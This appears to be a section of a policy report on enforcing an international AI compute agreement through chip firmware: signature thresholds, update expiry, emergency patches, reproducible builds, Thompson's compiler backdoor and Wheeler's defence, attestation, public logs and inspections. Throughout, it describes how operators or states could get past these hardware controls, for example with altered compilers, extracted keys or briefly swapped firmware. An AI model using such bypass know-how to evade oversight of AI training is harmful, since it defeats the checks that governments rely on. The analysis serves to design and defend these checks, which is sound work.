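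Chinese officials and state media suspected more. In 2025, after Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 AI chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, meaning a hidden means of access. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that Nvidia denied it. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) claimed that the American bill included provisions for a remote kill switch, which overstated the draft. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticises the bill, explains that the Commerce Department would have had to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. That assessment could have led to a requirement, but the draft did not itself require a kill switch.

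Nvidia opposes any built-in switch that could disable its chips. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written by its chief security officer in August 2025, argues that such a switch would create a single point of failure, since anyone who gained control of it could disable chips in hospitals or air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to access users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the device, and the government's access undermined users' trust. Nvidia considers remote-wipe features on phones different because they are optional software that the user controls.

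The point about concentrated power is sound and also applies to Nvidia's signing key. Whoever controls that key could sign firmware that stops a chip or removes a check, though an operator would still have to install it. A chip that has no kill switch today could receive one in its next update, so even if Nvidia's denial is accurate, D can rely on it only for the current firmware.

Supporters of built-in controls, such as CNAS, answer that licences and verification don't require hidden monitoring or back doors. CNAS argues that many of the necessary features already exist in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but concedes that commercial versions of these features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, maintains in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids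 kill switches.

The text is weaker than that. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require one. That wording does not necessarily prohibit the Secretary from doing so. The amendment would also let the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms later, after studying ways to prevent unauthorised use.

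By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passage. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it in March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it, with few changes, to the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

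By then, Nvidia had begun to require some tracking itself. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing, known as neoclouds, must run its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covered more than 100,000 chips, as many as the example authority has. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's servers reads data and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. The program reports on chips but does not control them, so it is not a kill switch. Nvidia made it compulsory for these customers through its own terms of business, before any law required it.

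D could follow most of this dispute through published laws and commercial announcements, but it is harder to learn what a chip maker can do. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the act's requirements. The semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, had called the same requirements potentially unworkable. D should get the manufacturer's answers written into the contract, including a list of every key that the chips accept.

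It should also ask which firmware goes to which country. Huizenga's text covers software and firmware mechanisms, lets the requirements vary by region and company, and exempts chips inside the United States. If the example authority had data centres in several countries, the manufacturer might have a lawful reason to supply different firmware to each. D's engineers could then find the agreed version on every chip in their own country while the chips in state A ran a different one.

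## Setting the rules for changing the code

In the example authority, two staff members can remove D's veto because a firmware update needs fewer signatures than a training run. The main remedy is to require that any state that must consent to an action also consent to changes in the code that checks its consent. *Part III* of the flexHEG report (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out how a group of states could do this. The hard part is handling disagreement, because a state that can block any update can also keep outdated or faulty code in place.

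### The approver scheme

Aarne and Petrie call the states that sign updates "approvers." They have in mind a small set of major states or blocs, with smaller countries perhaps sharing one seat. While assembling the device, the manufacturer stores each approver's public key in the guarantee processor, the security processor that controls the AI chip. The guarantee processor then accepts new firmware only if every approver has signed it.

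Each version has an expiry date. Early versions might last one month, while engineers are still finding bugs, and later ones three months or more. If the operators have not installed a newer version by the expiry date, as measured by a clock on the device, the chip locks. Without expiry, a state that disliked a new restriction could leave the old version on its chips. But expiry also unintentionally gives each approver the power to lock all the chips by refusing every update until the current version expires. The scheme therefore lets a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version.

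Rollback protection stops operators from installing a new version, showing it to inspectors and then going back to the old one. But when a new version has stricter rules, it also gives an advantage to the state that installs last, because the other states' chips are already bound by those rules and cannot go back. Expiry dates limit this advantage. If a version expires after 90 days and the approvers sign its replacement on day 60, a state that delays gains at most 30 days, though that may be enough to start a large training run.

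In *Part II* of the same report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest using renewable licences, like those CNAS proposes, to make operators install updates. Each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with. It can arrive by any channel, so the data centre does not need an internet connection. An operator with a three-month licence can still ignore an update for up to three months, but very frequent renewals are a burden.

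Under either arrangement, D has to read each update before signing it, because an update can change the rules for approving later ones. If D approves a version that requires only four signatures on the next, the other four states can pass every later update without D. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that minor changes could need fewer signatures, such as adjusting a number in a settings file within a fixed range. That would spare D's officials some work. But if one of those numbers is how many states must approve a training run, and its allowed range is three to five, a majority could end D's veto by lowering that number.

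### Ninety days with one refusal

Suppose the example authority adopts the scheme. All five states must now sign each firmware update, and the two staff members can no longer sign updates. Any three states can extend the current version by up to 90 days. Version 7 goes onto the chips on day 0.

- **Day 60.** The developers propose version 8. It corrects an error in how the chips count computation, and it also makes them report more about each run to the authority.
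- **Day 65.** A, B, C and D sign. E objects to the extra reporting and refuses. The chips count four valid signatures and reject the file.
- **Day 80.** A, B, C and D sign an extension of version 7. The chips need only three signatures for this, so they move the expiry date from day 90 to day 180.
- **Day 170.** If E still refuses version 8, the others can extend version 7 again.

E has blocked the change but cannot stop the chips from working. It also keeps its veto over training runs, because version 7 requires its signature on each one. The other four go without the correction. E might have signed an update that contained only the correction, so the members should insist that each update make only one change. Otherwise whoever writes the updates can attach an unpopular change to a necessary repair and blame the state that refuses the update.

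Extensions have to be tightly limited. The signed file should contain only the hash of the current version and a new expiry date. The chips should accept it only in the last two weeks before the version expires, and only if the new date is at most 90 days after the old one. Without these limits, three states could extend version 7 for 20 years and never need to agree on an update again. Anyone who can set back the device clock can also keep an expired version running without any signatures. A chip could count its own operating cycles instead, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could leave it idle to save up time.

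### Who can let the chips lock

If an extension needs *q* of the five signatures, any 6 − *q* states can block it. Those states can then threaten to let the chips lock unless they get what they want.

| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the old version running | Who can let the chips lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one state | Only all five together |
| 2 | Any two | Any four |
| 3 | Any three | Any three |
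| 4 | Any four | Any two |
| 5 | Only all five together | Any one state |

If extensions needed all five, E could have stopped 100,000 chips on day 90 and demanded concessions for restarting them. If they needed only one, no state could do this, but Aarne and Petrie describe a different abuse. All the approvers sign a stricter version after learning of some danger. One of them then secretly extends the old version and keeps using it in some of its data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a newer version exists.

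This is most serious for D when the old version has a flaw that lets operators skip D's signature. Suppose version 8 fixes the flaw and all five states sign it. Any three states can still extend version 7 on chips that have not yet installed the fix. Three states could therefore preserve a known bypass without D's agreement, even though every update needs all five signatures.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, each with a weakness. The first is to raise the extension threshold, which makes secret extensions harder but hostage-taking easier. With only three approvers, even a simple majority lets any two make demands of the third. The second is to have the chips attest to the version they run, but a state could claim that it had lost some chips in transit that it had actually moved to a secret site. The third is for each approver to keep its private key inside a guarantee processor that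 numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting files. They leave the details of this third remedy to further research. It would have to cover every copy of the key, because a state can easily show what it has signed but, as they observe, can hardly prove that it has signed nothing else.

With a fallback ruleset, an expired chip would revert to simple rules that allow small computations and forbid large ones, instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, because no later decision could forbid the small computations. Everyday services would continue during a dispute, so threatening to let a version expire would be less effective, and the authority might not need extensions. D should check whether the fallback permits large training runs without signatures. If it does, the operators can get around D by letting the firmware expire. Aarne and Petrie expect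 a good fallback to be very difficult to build into early devices.

They also consider a ratchet, a rule that later versions may only loosen restrictions. The simplest way to get one is to make updates voluntary, because operators will then install only what gives them more freedom. This protects chip owners from new demands, but it doesn't protect a state's veto. Removing the need for D's signature is itself a loosening, and operators might be glad to install it. D would still depend on the rule that it must sign every update.

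### A veto over repairs

If every state can veto updates, any state can block a repair, and a state might want a flaw left open. Suppose E's engineers discover a way to start a large run on version 7 chips without signatures. E tells nobody. When the developers propose a version that fixes the flaw, E says that more study is needed and withholds its signature. The other four states can extend version 7, but then their chips still obey the five-signature rule while E's do not. If they let version 7 expire instead, their own chips lock, and E's may keep running if the flaw also defeats the expiry check.

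Aarne and Petrie raise this possibility themselves. They think such a state might gain a substantial advantage, that others might take drastic steps to prevent it, and that fear of ending up on the losing side could make many key states reject such an agreement. Extensions stop E from shutting down its rivals' chips, but E remains the only state free of the rules.

How much E gains depends on what the others know. If nobody else has found the flaw, E is blocking only updates that would fix it by accident, and refusing one harmless-looking version after another would attract attention. If the others understand the flaw well enough to patch it, they may also be able to exploit it, in which case E loses its advantage but the agreement no longer binds anyone. The dangerous case is when E has spent months preparing and the others have just found out. They would need time to free their own chips,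 and E could use that time to build a lead.

This is one reason the authors favour a different type of agreement, in which the chips report what they have done but enforce nothing. Since no code would hold it back, a state that caught E cheating could abandon the limits the same day, so E would gain less by going first. They think this agreement would probably be more stable, provided that the reporting works. But D would have no veto, because it could retaliate after learning that a run had taken place but could not use the chips to block it.

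Another option is to let four of the five states approve repairs. E could then no longer block a patch alone, but D would lose that power too, and the other four could sign a "repair" that removes D's signature check. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this sort of reason. A majority could, for instance, write rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. They also concede that under unanimity, new restrictions can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept, and that each added approver makes agreement slower.

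No voting rule can let D veto harmful changes without also letting E veto useful ones, because nothing in the chips can detect which changes are harmful. D has to decide whether it fears harmful changes or blocked repairs more. If it joined mainly to stop runs it considers dangerous, it will probably accept the risk of blocked repairs. It should then put more effort into finding flaws early and inspecting the chips of any state that refuses a patch.

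### Urgent repairs

A serious flaw may not leave time for five governments to study a patch, so the authority will want an emergency route. Suppose all five states must sign ordinary updates, but any two of the three staff can sign an urgent one. A chip cannot judge whether a patch is urgent. It checks only the signatures, so two people can label any file urgent and install it. If several routes lead to the same change, the easiest one sets the real threshold, which here is

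min(5, 2) = 2

D is back where it started, even though the treaty now gives it a veto over updates.

Cryptocurrency systems have faced this problem in public. Drift Protocol, a trading platform, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's client alert, North Korean actors had tricked people there into trusting them. BlockSec, a security firm, reports that any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve administrative changes with immediate effect, so the other three added no protection once two had approved.

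Arbitrum is a rollup, a ledger that processes transactions outside Ethereum and records the results there. Its users elect a 12-member council that can replace its core code. Until 2024, seven members could approve a non-emergency upgrade. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) records a vote in which 83.8 per cent chose to raise this threshold to nine and keep the existing waiting period. According to Tally, a voting site, voters could also have chosen to remove the non-emergency route and lengthen the waiting period.

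Nine signatures are still enough for Arbitrum's Security Council to move money out of an address it doesn't control. In April 2026, after a theft from another project, Kelp DAO, some of the stolen money reached an Arbitrum address that only the thief could sign for. According to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council upgraded a contract so that the contract could send a transaction in someone else's name, moved the money, and restored the original code, all in one operation. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) adds that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the funds. Most people who replied to the announcement approved, but several asked what would stop the council from using the same power again, and one pointed out that nobody had published criteria for its use.

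The restored code matters most to D. A key holder's signature was briefly unnecessary, yet an inspector who compared the code before and after would have found no difference. On a public ledger, anyone can see the steps in between. On the authority's chips, rollback protection might leave a trace, because the old code would normally have to return under a higher version number. If version 9 is identical to version 7, D should ask why. A training run takes far longer than a transfer of money, but if the chips check signatures only at the start of the run, the altered code would need to be in place only briefly.

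The authority could limit its emergency route in several ways.

| Rule for urgent repairs | What it achieves | How it could fail D |
|---|---|---|
| Four of the five states must sign | One state cannot block a repair | The other four can remove D's signature check |
| A patch lapses after 14 days unless all five ratify it | A bad patch does not last | The operators can start a run within the 14 days |
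| A patch may only add restrictions | No patch can permit a run that D has refused | It may not repair the flaw |
| Every change waits 30 days after publication | D has time to examine it | The flaw stays open for 30 days, and D may have no power to object |

Letting the patch lapse gives only limited protection. If the chips check signatures only at the start of a run, one that begins on day 13 will continue after the patch has gone. The signers could also issue the same patch again on day 15. *Stages update*, from the rollup-rating organisation L2BEAT, addresses a similar problem by letting people outside a council pause a system in an emergency only if the pause expires and they must wait before imposing another. Rollback protection also stops the chips returning to the previous version when the patch lapses. The five states would have to sign a higher-numbered copy of that version in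 advance, or accept that the chips go to the fallback rules.

A patch that may only add restrictions gives D the most protection, but a chip cannot tell in general whether new code is stricter than old code. The emergency signers should therefore have no power over the code. They could control a separate stop list, which the checking code consults after it has counted the signatures:

run permitted = (all five signatures are valid) and (the run is not on the stop list)

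Nothing they put on the stop list can make up for a missing signature. If the signature check is faulty, the list cannot repair it but can block all large runs while the five states agree on a repair. Like a kill switch, the list works only if it reaches the chips, and their owner can withhold it. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable off switch is a permission that expires. A chip should therefore block large runs if it has not received a fresh copy of the list within, say, a week.

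Some existing bodies have similarly limited powers. ENS, which runs a naming system on Ethereum, has a council that can cancel decisions ENS members have voted for. ENS's *Security Council* states that the council cannot propose or amend decisions, and its authority expires. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin addresses the worry that a council that needs six of its eight members to act may be too slow to fix a critical bug. He suggests letting any single member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks. In the example authority, any one state could likewise halt large runs for 14 days while all five states studied a repair. That state should then have to wait before halting them again.

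Cancelling a bad decision should take few votes, even where approving a decision takes many. In August 2024, the foundation behind OP Mainnet, another rollup, switched off its automatic checks after bugs were found and took over the job of reporting results. The council could reverse a false report within seven days, but only if 10 of its 13 members acted. L2BEAT calculated that a false report would stand if four members failed to act, or if only one failed to act under a rule requiring all 13. (L2BEAT has since shortened the minimum period for challenging results to five days, according to an April 2026 notice listed in its *Methodology & Framework*.) If cancelling an emergency patch took all five states, any state that liked the patch could keep it. D should therefore be able to cancel one alone. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes a comparable rule at Scroll, where a small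 group can pause the system and a minority of the council can lift the pause.

### Delays before a change takes effect

The usual safeguard for non-urgent changes is a waiting period. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework* grades rollups partly on this wait. At Stage 1, at least 75 per cent of the council must agree to an immediate upgrade, and anyone else's upgrade must leave users seven days to withdraw their money. At Stage 2, users have 30 days, and the council can act at once only on errors that the system can prove, such as two valid proofs that contradict each other. Arbitrum's 2024 change had a planned wait of two weeks after the vote, split into periods of three, seven and four days.

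Many projects fall short of these standards. Bankless' *keeping l2s honest* reports that only eight of the 136 projects L2BEAT reviewed in mid-2025 had reached Stage 1. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) found that instant upgrades, which give users no time to leave, were still common, and recommended at least 30 days for any non-emergency change to withdrawals or to the checks on results. People who run such systems evidently want to keep the power to change them quickly, and D should expect the authority's staff to want the same.

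A 30-day delay would also help D less than it helps a rollup user, because the user can withdraw their money and leave, while D cannot withdraw its share of a half-trained model. D can protest, have engineers examine the new code, or switch off any chips on its own territory. If it can do none of these, the delay only gives it earlier notice of a change it cannot stop. *Beyond Stage 2* argues that 30 days may not be enough even for users of a ledger, because leaving can be very expensive and some applications restrict withdrawals.

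A fixed timetable would help D's inspectors more. Cardano, another blockchain, puts approved changes into effect only at set times, five days apart. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) explains that this lets everyone know exactly when the rules will change. An upgrade to a new version also requires enough of the network's operators to be running that version by the scheduled date. In one recent case, the threshold was 85 per cent, weighted by the operators' stake. If the authority changed firmware only on the first of each quarter, D would know when to look, and a change on any other day would need an explanation.

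### Code that nobody can change

If every rule for changing code has a weakness, D might prefer code that nobody can change. Rollup designers regard this as a reasonable position. L2BEAT argues that no reasonable waiting period can protect every user, and that the only way to remove the risk posed by those who control upgrades is to give up upgrades. The drawback is that the system gradually becomes less compatible with Ethereum as Ethereum changes.

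Making code permanent also makes its bugs permanent. L2BEAT warns that its grades do not measure this risk, and that a team can easily launch a very unsafe system that meets the Stage 2 rules. Buterin's calculation compares the chance of a serious bug with the chance that someone corrupts the council. The better the code, the stronger the case for running it without a council that can override it. By that comparison, the first firmware for a new kind of security processor would be a poor candidate for running without one.

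D also has less to gain from permanent code than a rollup user does, because the user usually has no say over upgrades. If D must sign every update, the others could change the code against its will only by deceiving its officials, putting pressure on its government, or exploiting a flaw. Permanent code would make such a flaw worse because no one could fix it.

A compromise would be to make only the update check permanent. The program built into the chip would require five signatures on any new firmware, and all the software above it could change. Such a program can be very short, so experts could examine every line. Petrie and colleagues are more doubtful about permanent rules on what future updates may contain, such as a ban on back doors. The rules would have to be written in a language general enough to be useful and simple enough to reason about, and the bottom layer that enforced them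 would have to be almost perfect from the start. Even a plain signature check cannot be entirely fixed, because if a state lost its private key and nobody could replace it, nobody could update the chips again.

Permanent code would last only as long as the chips. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that AI chips stop being useful for frontier development within 2.7 to 3.9 years of the next generation's launch. A flaw in the permanent code would therefore matter for only a few years. D's veto would also matter for only a few years, unless D secured the same check in the next generation of chips before the authority bought them.

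## Checking that the code in use is the code that was agreed

Suppose the example authority's chips now accept only firmware that all five states have signed. State D still has to establish that the file it signs does what the developers claim, and that the chips are running only that file. D can make the six checks below, in order.

| Check | What D learns if it succeeds | What could still be wrong |
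|---|---|---|
| Review of the source code | The program, as written, requires all five signatures | The developers may have made the chips' file from different source code |
| Reproducible build by each state | The reviewed source code produces one particular file | The translating program may have added something |
| Comparison of hashes | The file awaiting D's signature is the one D built | The chips may run another file |
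| Attestation by each device | The holder of a certain key reports that the agreed file was loaded | The key may not be inside a chip |
| Public log of signed versions | No version that the chips accept is secret | A published version may contain a bypass that nobody noticed |
| Unannounced inspection | The machines that inspectors opened match the records | The other machines may not |

### Building the file independently

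A reproducible build lets anyone turn the same source code into an identical program file. With one, D's engineers can read the source code, build the file on their own computers and compute its hash. If the hash matches that of the file the authority wants signed, nobody changed the file on the authority's build server. This comparison would have exposed the altered SolarWinds product before customers installed it.

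Builds are often not reproducible, meaning that the same source code can compile to different files. Russ Cox, who worked on the programming language Go, explains in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) that builds tend to include the current time, the user's name or the name of a folder. A change in any of these alters the hash as completely as a hostile edit would. If the authority's build has this problem, its staff can use it to explain away every mismatch, so D should insist on a reproducible build before the first version is installed on the chips.

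Large programs can be checked against their published source. The Go project published tools for rebuilding its software and used them, without running Ubuntu, to check the copy that the Ubuntu operating system distributes. But Cox observes that almost nobody checks the programs they download against the published source. The five states would have to assign people to do it.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

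A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can add instructions that are not in the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a lecture published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler so that it added a second password, known to him, when it translated the program that checks passwords at login. He also made it insert both alterations into the new compiler when it translated a clean copy of its own source code. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the source code, and they would survive each time someone rebuilt the compiler.

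Cox obtained the original code, 99 lines and a short script, from Thompson and ran it. By his account, a group at Bell Labs that received the compiler noticed something wrong only because a bug made it grow slightly each time it translated itself.

In the example authority, an altered compiler could recognise the checking code and leave out the test of D's signature. All five states could read the source code and find it correct. If they then built it with that compiler, their hashes would match because every build would contain the same bypass.

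In *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), Bruce Schneier recalled that security specialists had for years assumed there was no defence against the "trusting trust" attack, and he drew attention to a paper that offered one, David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (the copy now online is dated 2010). Wheeler's method uses a second, independent compiler. Let X be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code, Y the independent compiler, and c(*s*, X) the file that X produces from *s*.

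1. Translate *s* with X itself. The result, c(*s*, X), should be identical to X. If it isn't, the build is not reproducible and the test cannot go ahead.
2. Translate *s* with Y to get a new compiler, Y₁ = c(*s*, Y).
3. Translate *s* again, this time with Y₁, to get Y₂ = c(*s*, Y₁).
4. Compare Y₂ with X, bit by bit.

Y₁ will not look like X, because a different compiler produced it. But if *s* really is the source code of X, the two should behave the same way, so they should produce identical files from the same input. Y₂ should therefore equal X. Nobody runs X in steps 2 and 3, so hidden code in X cannot copy itself into the result. A mismatch means either that X contains something absent from its source code or that one of the test's conditions did not hold.

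The test assumes that neither Y nor the computers that run the test contain hidden code that affects *s* in the same way as hidden code in X. Y can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. Wheeler suggests using a compiler written by different programmers, running it on a different type of machine, or choosing one older than X, since its makers could hardly have planned for a program that did not yet exist. An old compiler should come from the original disks, because an attacker could have altered a downloaded copy.

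Rivalry among the states helps here. Compilers from two hostile governments are unlikely to contain the same hidden code, unless both governments adapted theirs from the same open-source project, which is quite possible. A small state without specialists could ask an ally's laboratory to run the test. Wheeler proposes that trusted organisations publish the hashes of files they have checked, and notes that this would work even for confidential source code.

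A successful test shows only that one file corresponds to one version of the source code. If the source code contains a visible bypass, the file will contain it too. Wheeler also describes an attacker who puts hidden code into the source of one release of a compiler and removes it from the next. Anyone who used the first release to build the second would carry the hidden code into the second, so the states should test every release they use.

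### One attestation, step by step

So far D has examined a file in its own laboratory. To find out what the chips have loaded, D can use attestation, in which a device produces a signed report about its software.

1. D's computer picks a random 256-bit number, the challenge, and sends it to one of the 100,000 chips.
2. When the chip last started, its built-in program computed the hash of each piece of firmware before running it. It recorded the results where later software could not erase them. This record is the measurement.
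3. The chip signs the challenge and the measurement together with its identity key, a private key that should never leave the chip.
4. D's computer checks the signature, then checks the chip maker's certificate, which states that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. It confirms that the answer contains the number it has just sent. An answer that someone recorded before the last update would contain an older number.
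6. It compares the measurement with the agreed value, which D worked out from its own build.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a standard architecture for this exchange, developed by the internet standards body IETF. The architecture separates the device, the party that judges its answer, and the party that acts on the judgement. If the authority judged the answers and told D that every chip had passed, D would be relying on the authority's word. D can instead judge the answers itself, using open-source software that already exists.

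The measurement must include the key list and the settings as well as the program. Otherwise someone could edit either one and the chip would still report the agreed value.

**Who issued the identity key.** D knows that a key belongs to a chip only because the chip maker has certified it. If the maker also certified keys stored on an ordinary server, that server could respond in place of thousands of chips running other code. A thief who extracted a key from a real chip could do the same on a smaller scale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider key extraction the main security problem for chips that report their location, since anyone with the key could report a false location.

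D has to trust the built-in program to measure the firmware correctly. Even an accurate report covers only what the chip loaded at start-up. If a flaw lets an intruder alter the firmware in memory an hour later, the chip will keep reporting the agreed value. An operator could also run different firmware for a while and then restart the chip with the agreed version. Security chips in ordinary computers count their restarts and can include the count in their reports. D should ask for the same here, and for an explanation whenever the count rises.

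Even if D receives valid answers under 100,000 different keys, it learns nothing about a chip that is not on its list, because nobody queries that chip.

If the operators report that 3,000 chips have failed and don't respond, D would need to see the broken chips, because a chip that someone has moved to another building wouldn't respond either. The agreement could require all large runs to stop if more than a few hundred chips were missing.

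Academic researchers published physical attacks in 2025 which imply that an operator with modest equipment can defeat the protections of some Intel and AMD processors and forge their attestations. Both companies replied that their products were not designed to resist such attacks. D therefore cannot treat an answer from a machine in the operator's hands as proof. Scher and Thiergart had already doubted that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by such attackers among the problems that still need research.

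### A public log of every version

D can use attestation to learn which version a chip reports, but not which other versions the chip would accept, such as the laboratory firmware with its checks switched off. If the chips refuse any file that is not in a public log, D can use the log to see every version they could accept.

The log is a list that its keeper can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries without being detected. Software combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash represents the whole list. Changing an old entry changes that hash. Proving that one version is in a list of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or ten for a thousand versions, which is few enough for a chip to check. The keeper could still show one list to D and another to the chips. To detect this, the states should check that they all have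 the same latest overall hash and that it matches the one the chips report.

Apple runs a large system of this kind called Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple enters the measurement of every production version in a public log, and a user's device encrypts its request so that only servers whose attestation matches an entry can read it. Apple promised to publish the software within 90 days of the entry, and it gives researchers tools to run it on a Mac. It has also released the source code of some of the parts most important for security.

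The log and the published software would work for an AI authority with few changes, but D would need to receive each version before it is installed, because ninety days later a training run might already be over.

The iPhone's power to refuse carries over to D only in part. If an iPhone withholds its data, the server has nothing to work on, but after a bypass D gains nothing by withholding its signature. Holding a key share would put D closer to the iPhone's position. D could release its share of the key to a model's weights only to machines whose attestation matches the log, and machines running any other version could not decrypt them.

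States could not copy Apple's own role. Apple designs the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software and operates the data centres. Outsiders cannot rebuild all the software because Apple has not published all the source code. These arrangements give users real protection against an intruder or a dishonest employee, but less against Apple itself or a government that could give Apple orders. States that distrust the operator would have to divide Apple's jobs among themselves.

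### Unannounced inspection

Inspectors can check a chip without relying on its answers. They choose machines at random, read the stored firmware with their own equipment and compare its hash with the agreed one. They don't need to open many. If someone had altered 10,000 of the 100,000 chips to carry out a secret run, each random choice would have a 90 per cent chance of missing them. Thirty choices would all miss with a probability of

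0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The calculation assumes that the operators cannot restore the agreed firmware before the inspectors arrive. If the host government takes a week to issue the inspectors' visas, the operators have time to restore it, though the version numbers and restart counts may show that something changed.

Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often make up for missing technology. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that people can. They set out six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, three based on technical devices and three on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical ones until much more research is done, whereas interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation. A technician told to load unfamiliar firmware on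 a Sunday may be D's best source. How much staff would reveal is uncertain, since it depends on how many of them know about the change and how loyal they are.

### More code than a delegation can read

All of these checks are useless if the agreed source code itself contains a bypass, so someone has to read it. AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code there is to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked staff to double their output with AI. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI did not necessarily cause all of this increase. The researchers' main estimate of its effect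 is a factor of 1.46, and they consider the company unusually favourable to such tools.

The company did not find enough reviewers to keep up. The number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

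He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to reverse. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but D can infer little from it about a bypass, because developers reverse a change when something stops working, and firmware that ignores D's signature would still work.

Suppose the authority employs 50 developers who write code at the April 2026 rate, and D's delegation has four engineers who only review code. The developers produce 2,215 changes a month. The engineers have about 640 working hours a month, or 17 minutes per change, compared with 36 minutes at the earlier rate. Seventeen minutes may be enough to understand a typical change, which at this company had grown from 35 lines to 61, but it is not enough to find a flaw that a skilled programmer has carefully hidden. The engineers would also have no time left for builds or inspections.

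Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. Humans consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no signs of AI use. For contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The typical gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other changes was only about 8 percentage points, and it disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people wrote with AI help were closed without explicit review, and that developers with little previous stake in the code got their changes approved faster than core members did.

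D should probably use AI reviewers too. They can read every change and pick out those that affect signatures, keys or start-up. But if D used the authority's reviewing system, whoever controlled that system could make it overlook one change. D needs a system under its own control, and engineers to examine what it finds.

### A small program that rarely changes

A better answer is to give the delegation less to read. The authority's developers can rewrite the software for scheduling, cooling and networking every day if none of it can start a large run. D needs to give its full attention only to the checking code and the start-up code beneath it. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode for the test is twenty lines long, and a working version would also need the cryptography, the clock and the update check. It might still be small enough for four engineers to read line by line.

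The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal would suit such a program. Petrie and Aarne add that its makers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. If the program on this processor changes only once a year, D can spend months on each version, and a second change within the year will stand out.

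A short program is also a realistic candidate for formal proof. Engineers write down the property they want in mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the program has it for every possible input. For the example authority, the property might be:

permit(r) = true ⇒ for every i in {A, B, C, D, E}, the signature sᵢ on r is valid under key kᵢ

Testing can show that the program refused a thousand requests that lacked D's signature, but a proof shows that it will refuse every such request, including those nobody thought to test. Proofs have worked for programs much longer than twenty lines. In 2009, researchers completed one for the nearly 9,000 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. The work took roughly 20 person-years. Others later extended the proof to the machine instructions, so that users no longer had to trust the compiler. Doing the same for the checking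 code would deal with Thompson's problem there.

The proof would still depend on how the property is stated and on the hardware. If k_D in the formula stands for whatever key is stored in D's place, the program can still satisfy the property after someone has replaced D's key. D's engineers should therefore read the formula as carefully as the program. The proof also assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly and that no other component can start a run. Petrie and Aarne quote a description of Nvidia's chips in which one management processor has access to everything, including the memory controllers. If the firmware on a similar processor could start a run on the authority's chips, D would have to review that firmware as well.

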